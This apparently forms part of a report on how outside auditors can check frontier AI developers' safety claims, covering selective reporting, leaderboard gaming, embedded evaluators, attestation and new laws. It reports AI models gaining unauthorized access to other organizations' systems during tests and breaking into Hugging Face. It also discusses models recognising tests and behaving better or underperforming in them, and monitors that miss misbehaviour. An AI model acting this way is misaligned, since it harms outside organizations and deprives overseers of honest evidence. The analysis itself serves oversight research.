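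In a *third-party audit*, an outside body assesses a developer's claims or systems. The auditor often depends on *developer-run evaluations*, which are tests the developer carried out itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Even when auditors see confidential material, developers have a lot of influence over the audit's timing, scope and publication.

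### Reading, retesting and independent testing

An auditor can read the developer's results, retest the developer's systems, or test them independently. Many audits combine these approaches, but each gives the developer control over different things.

| | What the auditor does | Who controls selection | How the developer could fabricate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Studies the developer's results and reasoning | The developer, which chose the tests, the runs and the documents | By inventing results |
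| Retesting | Repeats the developer's tests, or chooses among them, on the developer's systems | The developer offers a menu and the auditor picks from it | By supplying a different model or altered test software |
| Independent testing | Designs and runs its own tests | The auditor picks the tests, but the developer usually decides which models it sees and for how long | By supplying a different model |

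In all three cases the auditor could also invent its findings, as auditors in Gujarat did, so either the developer or the auditor could mislead the observer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, divides the field in a similar way. It calls an assessment *confirmatory* if it examines the developer's own evaluations. A confirmatory assessor may read the developer's work, to review the test design or the reasoning from results to conclusions, or may rerun the tests. In a *robustness* assessment, the outside party chooses its own methods.

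Reviewing a test's design can reveal that the test was badly chosen. The Forum's examples include a biological weapons test that really measures general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise that measures skill at puzzles. A developer that picks such a test doesn't need to hide the results afterwards. But the Forum acknowledges that a design review can't catch errors that arise only when the test runs. Rerunning the test often catches these errors, for instance when a model is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the wording of a question.

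Suppose a developer may release a model if it solves fewer than 15 of 100 dangerous tasks. A risky model solves each task with probability 0.2 and a safer one with probability 0.1. In a single run, the safer model stays under the limit 93% of the time and the risky one 8% of the time, so the safer model is 11.5 times as likely to pass. An auditor who starts at even odds should be 92% confident after a pass that the model is the safer one.

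If the developer ran the test ten times and showed only the lowest score, the risky model would meet the limit 57% of the time and the safer one almost always. The ratio of these probabilities drops to 1.8, and the auditor's belief drops to 64%. If she then reruns the test once herself and the model meets the limit again, she can multiply her odds by the full 11.5, which raises her belief to 95%. Even if she suspects that the developer invented its score, her own run alone justifies a belief of 92%.

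A developer can end up with ten scores to choose from without being dishonest. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, itself a developer, has warned that results can change with the arrangement of answer options or a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A team that tries several formats and keeps the one that seems most sensible may be selecting among scores without noticing.

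### Levels of access and levels of assurance

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to study it. The paper proposes three levels of access because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term.

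| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Minimal | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Also sees some internals, such as the probabilities behind each output | Substantial | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Sees all internals and can retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

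Time is often the tightest limit on an outside audit. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An auditor can hardly design new tests in a week, so she is likely to use the developer's.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much readers must still take on trust. AAL-1 is the lowest level and, in their view, the best of current practice. At this level, an auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, she sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. She could rule out serious deception by the developer only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically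 or organizationally feasible.

An audit can rate high on one scale and low on the other. An auditor might get every internal detail of one model, which would be AL3 access, while the developer decides which model she sees and what she may publish. Readers would still have to take a great deal on trust.

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

A developer can select results even when an outside body runs every test. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a public ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also looked for unreleased models by entering contests and asking the anonymous models who had made them.

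"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that LMArena let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. This practice can mislead even if every vote is genuine. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

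LMArena replied that private tests help companies find the version that people prefer, that other providers were welcome to submit more models too, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use. The first point has some force, because if the versions really differ, a company that picks the best of 27 gets a better model, and part of the gain in score is real. New votes after release also reduce the part of a score that is due to luck, provided the company releases the version it tested. Meta reached second place with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation but released a different version for download, which ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

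LMArena updated its rules after the Llama 4 episode. In response to Singh and colleagues, it also said it would change how often it showed each model to voters. It did not agree to publish every private score, so a reader who sees one score from a company still can't tell how many others the company saw.

### Which AI evidence anyone can obtain again

In Strulovici's theory, experts can keep each other honest if someone can always obtain the evidence again, but information attrition undermines this. None of the works on AI auditing above separates evidence that can be obtained again from evidence that can't. The following sorting applies his distinction to AI.

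| Evidence | Can anyone obtain it again? | What ends the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a stored model | Yes, as often as they like | The developer deletes the model or withdraws access |
| Answers to secret test questions | Only until the questions leak | Later models train on them |
| Logs of what a model did | Yes, while the logs exist | The developer deletes them |
| An incident inside a company | No | It happens once and leaves only logs and memories |
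| What an auditor can see on site | Only during the engagement | The contract ends |

Unlike a blood sample, a stored model isn't used up by testing, so an audit can be repeated as long as the model's owner allows access. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication requires continued access to the same model after newer ones have replaced it. If a developer retires a model a few months after an audit, others can no longer check the result.

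Secret test questions are more like samples. An auditor has to send them to the developer's computers, and once they reach the training data, a high score may reflect memorization. Singh and colleagues found that extra training on Chatbot Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on an automated stand-in for the site. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 freely downloadable models had received a combined 30%. Auditors can write new questions, so the supply has no fixed limit and Strulovici's most pessimistic theorem doesn't apply. But few specialists can write questions about biological weapons, so each new set is expensive.

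Logs can be searched again, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

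The prospect of an audit exposed that error before the auditor started work, but only because Anthropic had kept the January logs. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's figure of 481 million. When an incident damages another organization, as these did, the victim has some evidence of it, but outsiders have none if the incident stays inside the company.

### What METR learned by reading

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has repeatedly audited Anthropic by reading the company's own reports. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative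 answer.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that, based on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own evaluations and the model's record since release supported it. If the model had been able to automate a whole field of research, some of its many users would probably have reported it.

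The auditor can sometimes compare the full record with the public one, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Because of these examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

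Jurkovic and colleagues still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. A reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion about risk while trusting the monitoring too much, and that mistake would matter more with a more capable model.

This is one case, and it doesn't show that Anthropic hid the examples because they were unflattering. Describing what a monitor missed could help someone evade it, which is a good reason to keep the description private. But the examples that are dangerous to publish are often the ones that would lower readers' confidence in the safeguards, so even a rule meant only to prevent misuse can withhold more bad news than good.

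### Auditors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 two developers agreed to let auditors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that a company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outside evaluators should examine it and publish reasoned conclusions. METR has the deepest access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a middle tier of evaluators will see less but can publish without approval, while the lowest tier does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

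OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
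| What the company can keep out of print | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the auditor can say about the limits | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether METR thinks the removal justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

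METR's work at OpenAI will focus on one large training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist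 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Agreeing the scope in advance is a form of selection, made before the auditor sees any evidence, so Transluce's right to publish refused requests is valuable. In Dye's model, doubt about whether experts have evidence protects those who stay silent. A published refusal removes that doubt because readers learn that a particular piece of evidence exists and that the company chose to withhold it, although security may have been the reason.

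### Redactions, vetoes and delays

When a developer redacts an auditor's report, it selects which evidence readers see. Readers can largely ignore this selection if they know the rule behind it and the rule doesn't depend on how bad the findings are. Anthropic's current terms with METR come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes narrow categories of redaction, such as customer data. A right to remove anything non-public gives the company much more choice. Anthropic had that broader right over METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November.

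Auditors can partly compensate for redactions by disclosing how much they matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the text said so. A reader can therefore treat the published evidence as roughly complete. METR also investigated how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that some of the findings that most informed its view of the risk "were redacted". In this case the reader knows that important evidence is missing and what METR concluded after seeing it, but can rely on that conclusion only as far as she trusts METR.

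Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not use it. The reviewers report that they made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions. A veto can leave the evidential value of a published favourable review unchanged. Suppose an auditor writes a favourable review of a sound safety case 80% of the time and of a weak one 20% of the time, and the company blocks half of the unfavourable reviews. A published favourable review still has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the safety case being sound, because the company never blocks favourable reviews.

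A company's veto over publication can mislead readers when no review appears. If readers know that the company commissioned a review, they can infer from silence that it blocked a bad one, and a reader whose confidence in the system was 50% should lower it to 20%. If they thought there was only a 10% chance of a review, their confidence should fall only to just over 49%. A veto is therefore much less useful to a company that has to announce its audits. It can still influence a published review if the auditor softened the wording to avoid being blocked.

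OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Readers would then find it hard to tell a report delayed because its findings are bad from one that is slow for other reasons, as they do with late clinical trials. Delay is also a bigger problem for AI than for most drugs. METR's November review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so its findings were almost four months old when the public read them.

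### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so even an auditor who designs every question herself can get misleading results. Tests often look artificial, and a model trained on many similar exercises may respond to the signs of a test by behaving unusually well or by performing below its ability. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI that found such differences in behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

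Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to never misbehave or to misbehave in 5% of real tasks. She runs 200 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the faulty model never recognises a test, it would pass all 200 only once in about 28,500 audits, so she can be almost certain that the model is sound. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those, it would misbehave in only one test in 200 on average. It would then pass the whole audit 37% of the time, so her confidence that the model is sound should rise from 50% to just 73%. She would need nearly 590 tests without misbehaviour to reach 95%.

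If the faulty model recognises every test and passes it, clean results have a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of them would help the auditor distinguish it from a sound model. The auditor would be like someone watching Bird and Frug's informed expert, except that the selection would happen inside the model and the developer might be as badly misled as the auditor.

She can look for this by reading the model's written reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues note can help distinguish real inability from a poor performance. She can also study what models do in ordinary work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether models undermine their developers' controls during OpenAI's internal use, as well as in tests. However, the developer owns the records of real use and decides which ones she sees. Her own tests avoid that selection, but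 the model can more easily recognise them as tests.

### Reasons for more confidence, and where they fail

Strulovici's pessimistic results assume that nobody cares about the truth and that it never comes out. Neither assumption fits AI developers exactly.

Courts can punish a developer that deceives the public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents, so a developer considering inventing a result has to think about who may later read its records. But if the chance of exposure is 2%, the penalty must exceed 50 times the developer's gain to deter it. Cases also tend to follow visible harm,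 as with the Hugging Face break-in, which had a victim outside the company. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage a developer from running tests whose results would look bad in court.

Developers also compete for a reputation for safety. Altman made his promise of deep access in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. The auditors published the terms of the November agreements, so critics could see that the agreements fell short of his promise. Reputation is a weaker check on things that outsiders can't see, such as how many times a company ran a test. Auditors have reputations to protect too, which should make them reluctant to approve a weak case, but they need the developer's consent to audit it again. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, yet OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access.

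Many people at these companies care about the truth. According to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest and publicly criticized the industry's safety culture. In Strulovici's theory, even a small chance that someone will reveal the truth can keep others honest if enough is at stake.

Staff are a better safeguard against a large fabrication than against a quiet omission, because more people would know about the fabrication. Suppose each employee who knows about a deception has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A fabrication that 1,000 people know about would stay secret less than 1% of the time, while a colleague's omission of an awkward result from a report, known to five people, would stay secret more than 97% of the time.

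Companies can also make it harder for staff to speak. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during a collaboration with outsiders, and thezvi worries that this will deter others. Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

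Anyone's ability to test a model after its release is probably the most reliable protection. Thousands of outsiders could contradict a developer that exaggerates its model's safety, and this kind of evidence helped persuade METR about Claude Opus 4.6. But it comes too late to prevent harm from the release itself. Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards on a public version can hide the model's capabilities, and that usage limits may stop outsiders from running enough tests to get a clear answer.

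Outsiders can't test a model that its developer never releases, even though the developer's staff may rely on it every day. Transluce will have access to at least one such model at OpenAI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but the published report can cover only models already available to the public.

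## What independent checks buy and which faults they catch

An observer can learn the truth even if only a small share of results are independent, as long as those results keep coming. Suppose she reads a stream of reports on one product, each giving a result from the standard test, which has an accuracy of 0.6. An auditor picks and runs one test in 20, and the developer arranges the other 19 so that they reveal nothing. The observer can ignore those 19. Each of the auditor's results still moves her log-odds towards the truth by 0.081 on average, so she needs about 36 of them to reach 95% confidence. That takes about 730 reports, compared with 36 if all the reports were honest.

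She also has to know which results the auditor chose. If the reports are unmarked, a developer that knows its product's quality can offset the auditor's results with its own. The developer shows passes 49.5% of the time if the product is good and 50.5% of the time if it is bad. Half of all the reports are then passes either way, so the reports never change her belief.

If the auditor's test had an accuracy of 0.8, each result would move the log-odds by 0.83, about ten times as much as a result from the standard test, and reaching 95% confidence would take only about 70 reports. The better test is therefore worth buying if it costs less than ten times as much.

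### Why observers stop paying for checks

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys models of people who act in turn and see what earlier people chose. In one model, each person can pay for a private test before choosing. Suppose the first buyer of a product pays for the test, gets a pass and accepts the product. The second buyer can infer the pass, so she puts the chance that the product is good at 60%. A failure on her own test would only bring her back to 50%, where accepting is as good as rejecting. The test can't improve her choice, so she won't pay anything for it, and neither will anyone after her. They all copy the first buyer, who is wrong 40% of the time.

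In a model by Burguet and Vives, people can buy information as precise as they like. Their beliefs approach certainty only if the first small amount of precision costs almost nothing. Bikhchandani and colleagues report the same conclusion from several other models, and note that each buyer ignores how her test benefits people who come later. This is an argument for having a public body or shared fund pay for checks.

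An observer who can buy many tests before a single decision also stops before she is certain. If a wrong decision would cost her 100 times as much as a standard test, she should stop when passes outnumber failures by four, or failures outnumber passes by four. She is then 84% confident, so about one decision in six is wrong. If a mistake would cost 1,000 times as much as a test, she should wait for a gap of 11, which makes her almost 99% confident.

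A developer can exploit the point at which the observer stops buying tests. Suppose half of its products are good, and it vouches for all of those and for one in six of the bad ones. When it vouches for a product, an observer who knows this is 86% confident that the product is good. In the first example, that is enough for her to buy no tests, so the bad products go through unexamined. If the developer vouched for a third of the bad ones, her confidence would be only 75% and she would start testing again. The developer can therefore deceive her about some products, as long as it is honest often enough that checking isn't worthwhile. She can prevent this by committing in advance to a fixed number of checks, although many of them will look like a waste of money when she has to buy them.

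### Repeating the tests that a developer reports

The auditor also has to choose a check that suits the fault she suspects.

| Check | Fault it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating reported tests | Invented results | Results the developer left out |
| Complete logs and registered tests | Results the developer left out | Invented results, and runs outside the log |
| Planted failures | A process that overlooks or buries failures | Failures unlike the planted ones |
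| Attested or zero-knowledge evaluations | Altered scores and swapped models | Badly chosen tests and unreported attempts |
| Secret samples of real use | Good behaviour only during tests | Rare failures outside the sample |

Suppose a developer reports *n* results, of which it invented *k*, and the auditor repeats *m* of them at random. If a repeat always exposes an invented result, the chance that she finds at least one is

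$$1 - \binom{n-k}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}$$

The fraction is the chance that all *m* of her repeats fall on genuine results. If the developer fabricated 5 of 100 results, she has a 68% chance of catching at least one with 20 repeats, and she needs 45 repeats to raise that to 95%. If the developer fabricated only one, 20 repeats give her a 20% chance of catching it, and a fine would have to exceed four times the developer's gain to deter the fabrication. Repeating tests therefore works much better against widespread fabrication than against a single important fabricated result.

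Noisy tests weaken the check. If a repeat exposes an invented result only half the time, 20 repeats have a 41% chance of exposing at least one of the five, and the auditor needs 90 repeats for a 95% chance. On the standard test, a mismatch doesn't show that anyone cheated, because a bad product that really did pass once will fail a repeat 60% of the time. She can therefore compare only the overall pass rates. Replacing five results on a bad product with invented passes adds about three passes to the total, but chance typically moves a total of 100 results by about five, so she couldn't detect the invention however often she repeated the tests. With AI models, the developer can help by storing the exact model, prompts and random settings, so that a repeat should give nearly the same output.

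The developer must not be able to influence which results the auditor repeats. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a method that also protects against a dishonest auditor. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to its data, made up of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers that neither side controls determines which items the developer must reveal.

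A developer could still make several commitments in secret and use the one that drew the most favorable sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor sees 100. The developer would escape detection 35% of the time with one attempt and 88% of the time with five. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have independent servers accept only one commitment under each name, and the developer and auditor agree on the name in advance. They stress that the sample can show the quality of the committed items but not whether the developer committed everything it had.

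Repeating the reported tests also can't show whether a developer reported its results selectively. If a developer ran 100 different tests, failed 30 and reported only the other 70, repeats of those 70 could all match its report. If it ran one noisy test several times and reported the best score, repeats would score lower on average, but the auditor couldn't tell from this whether the developer had selected the score or invented it.

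### Logs, registered tests and a limit on hidden runs

To find missing results, the auditor needs to know which tests the developer ran. In the earlier release test, her confidence that the model was the safer kind fell from 92% to 64% if the developer could have shown her the best of ten runs. A complete log proving that the developer made at most two runs raises her confidence to 87%, and a log that leaves open the possibility of a third raises it to 82%.

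A limit on the number of tests per batch can also determine whether the observer ever learns the truth. Suppose a developer shows her one result from each batch, and each test is 90% accurate. With seven tests per batch, the developer can hide the truth forever. With a limit of six, the observer is certain to learn it eventually, but reaching 95% confidence takes about 370 reports if the developer does its best to obstruct her. With a limit of three, it takes about seven. Auditors should therefore try to keep the limit well below the point at which learning fails.

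An auditor can't tell from a log whether the developer made other runs elsewhere. *MemStrata* (2026), a report on a memory system for language models, acknowledges that hashes and signatures can't stop a dishonest reporter from inventing a run or picking favourable results outside the test software. The auditor could compare the log with records of computer use, but a small test is easy to hide among a large company's other work.

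Registration means filing a test plan before running the test. If the result never appears, readers know it is missing, and if the developer changes what it measures, readers can see the change by comparing the report with the plan. Turner and colleagues exposed misreported antidepressant trials in a similar way, by comparing journal articles with the FDA's reviews of the same trials. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting AI tests, asks whether the developer also tested earlier versions without reporting the results. It also asks about hashes of test plans, which let a developer keep a plan private and later prove that it was fixed in advance.

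Registration has its own loopholes. A developer could register ten private plans and reveal only the one that worked, so the registry has to show how many plans each developer filed. The developer could also delay an unwelcome result indefinitely if there is no enforceable deadline. It could even register a test and invent the score without running it, so the auditor still needs to repeat some tests.

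### Planting failures

An auditor can plant failures to learn whether a developer's process finds and reports them. For example, she could add fake records of misbehaviour to the logs that the developer scans for incidents. Anthropic's first scan of its cybersecurity tests missed a set of transcripts that contained a real incident. A fake incident planted in the same set would have revealed the gap.

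Suppose she plants 20 failures and the company reports them all. A process that reports only 80% of failures would catch all 20 about 1% of the time, so she can nearly rule it out. A process that reports 95% would catch them all 36% of the time. To rule out the 95% process with 95% confidence, she would need to plant 59 failures and see every one reported.

These figures depend on staff treating planted failures exactly like real ones. If staff can recognise the planted failures, they may report all of them and hide the real ones. The auditor usually needs someone inside the company to help plant the failures, and that person might warn colleagues. She also learns only about the kinds of failure she thought to plant, and she must remove the planted failures before they reach a published report.

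### What cryptographic evaluations prove

Auditors and developers often don't trust each other with their secrets. The developer wants to protect its model, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions out of training data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run the test inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer that its owner can't read or alter. The steps are:

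1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The developer loads its encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions and test software.
3. The computer runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, software and questions.
4. A public log stores the statement.

The developer then can't alter the score or claim it for a different model. If the developer serves the model from the same kind of protected computer, users can also confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

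The prototype was slow and expensive. Running a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a fairly small model, cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference was because Schnabl and colleagues had to use general-purpose processors. Newer hardware has largely removed this obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that protected graphics processors add under 7% overhead for a model of the same size and near zero for larger ones. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that covers several linked processors, which the largest models need.

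Everyone still has to trust the hardware maker. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, newer designs have also given up some resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed, which matters if the developer owns the machine. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four major vendors' interfaces it examined offered this kind of protected computing, so their customers can't yet use it to check which model is answering them.

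A *zero-knowledge proof* uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware to convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer then proves that a model with those weights gets a stated score on stated text. Such proofs require a lot of computing, and Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind as orders of magnitude slower.

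Both methods can prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test measured the right thing. A developer could also rehearse the test privately, or run ten protected tests and publish one, unless every run automatically enters the public log.

A valid proof can accompany a misleading score. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a developer who knows the test data in advance can prepare a model that does well on those data and badly on new data of the same kind. They found that six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. They propose using test data that are independent of the model and its training. In practice, the developer should commit to a model before seeing the questions, and the auditor should use new questions each time.

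Models that recognise tests and behave better in them pose a different problem. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes that the auditor pick a random sample of real uses before they happen and publish a commitment to the list, which stays secret until she reveals it afterwards. The model can't identify those cases, so it can't treat them differently. The faulty model in the earlier example misbehaved in 5% of real tasks but recognised 90% of tests. It would misbehave in only 0.5% of artificial tests, compared with 5% of the secret sample. However, the auditor has to read real users' conversations, and she finds the misbehaviour only after it has happened.

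### Who chooses and pays the auditor

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as a one-page voluntary agreement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

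Illinois has gone further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July. The act's compulsory audit has no counterpart in California or New York law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). California instead regulates the auditors through two laws its governor signed in September, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarizes. The table compares the three arrangements, using a text of the Illinois bill from before it was signed.

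| | White House accord | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No, but the signatories have promised one | Yes, every year from 2028, if revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The developer | The company, from registered auditors only from 2029 |
| What does the auditor examine? | Whether safety controls, monitoring and detection work | Whether the developer obeyed the act | Controls needed to comply with state law |
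| What protects independence? | A promise that the auditor will be independent | No financial interest on either side, and no pay that depends on findings | No interest likely to impair objectivity, no review of the auditor's own work, and a 12-month gap for former staff |

The Illinois developer also pays its auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform there. That reform combined random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements. Neither the accord nor the two states' laws combine all three.

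Developers can look for a lenient auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose, as before, that an auditor approves 80% of sound safety cases and 20% of weak ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. A developer that can privately consult five such auditors and hire one that approves will get an approval for a weak case 67% of the time, if their judgments are independent. The likelihood ratio of an approval then drops to 1.5, the same as one pass on the standard test. The Illinois ban on pay that depends on findings doesn't prevent this, because the developer can choose the auditor before any payment. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for auditors, and call for urgent study of ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

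The accord's auditors might catch a monitoring system that doesn't work. But the accord specifies neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore hire an auditor that repeats no tests and never asks for a complete list of runs, which would leave fabrication and selection largely unchecked.

The Illinois act deals better with selection, because the auditor can see all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. But the developer writes the safety framework it has to follow, so it can comply fully while using weak tests, and the act doesn't require auditors to repeat any tests. It does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer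 with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

California's rules make it harder for developers to hire an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, but don't require an audit. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to commission one, and readers can infer little from its absence. Developers do have some incentive to commission an audit, since courts may treat it as relevant if somebody sues over harm from a model.

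The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't define "appropriate" access, so outside evaluators could get too little access to repeat important tests or find missing ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with earlier California and New York laws that mainly require developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results. Requiring disclosure can expose some omissions, but it does little against invented results unless someone checks them.

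Developers can reasonably object that thorough audits are expensive. In the earlier example, 45 repeats for every 100 reported results would raise the cost of testing by nearly half. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower some costs but accept that others will remain and rise with the level of assurance. An auditor can save money by concentrating repeats on the few results that a release decision depends on, since a random sample would probably miss a single invented result among them.

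Confidentiality is a harder objection, because a full report could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict contracts. The Illinois act lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read material on company premises. Developers can also redact both the published report and the state's copy, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as security allows. However, an auditor who leaves without copies may be unable to show others the evidence behind her conclusions.
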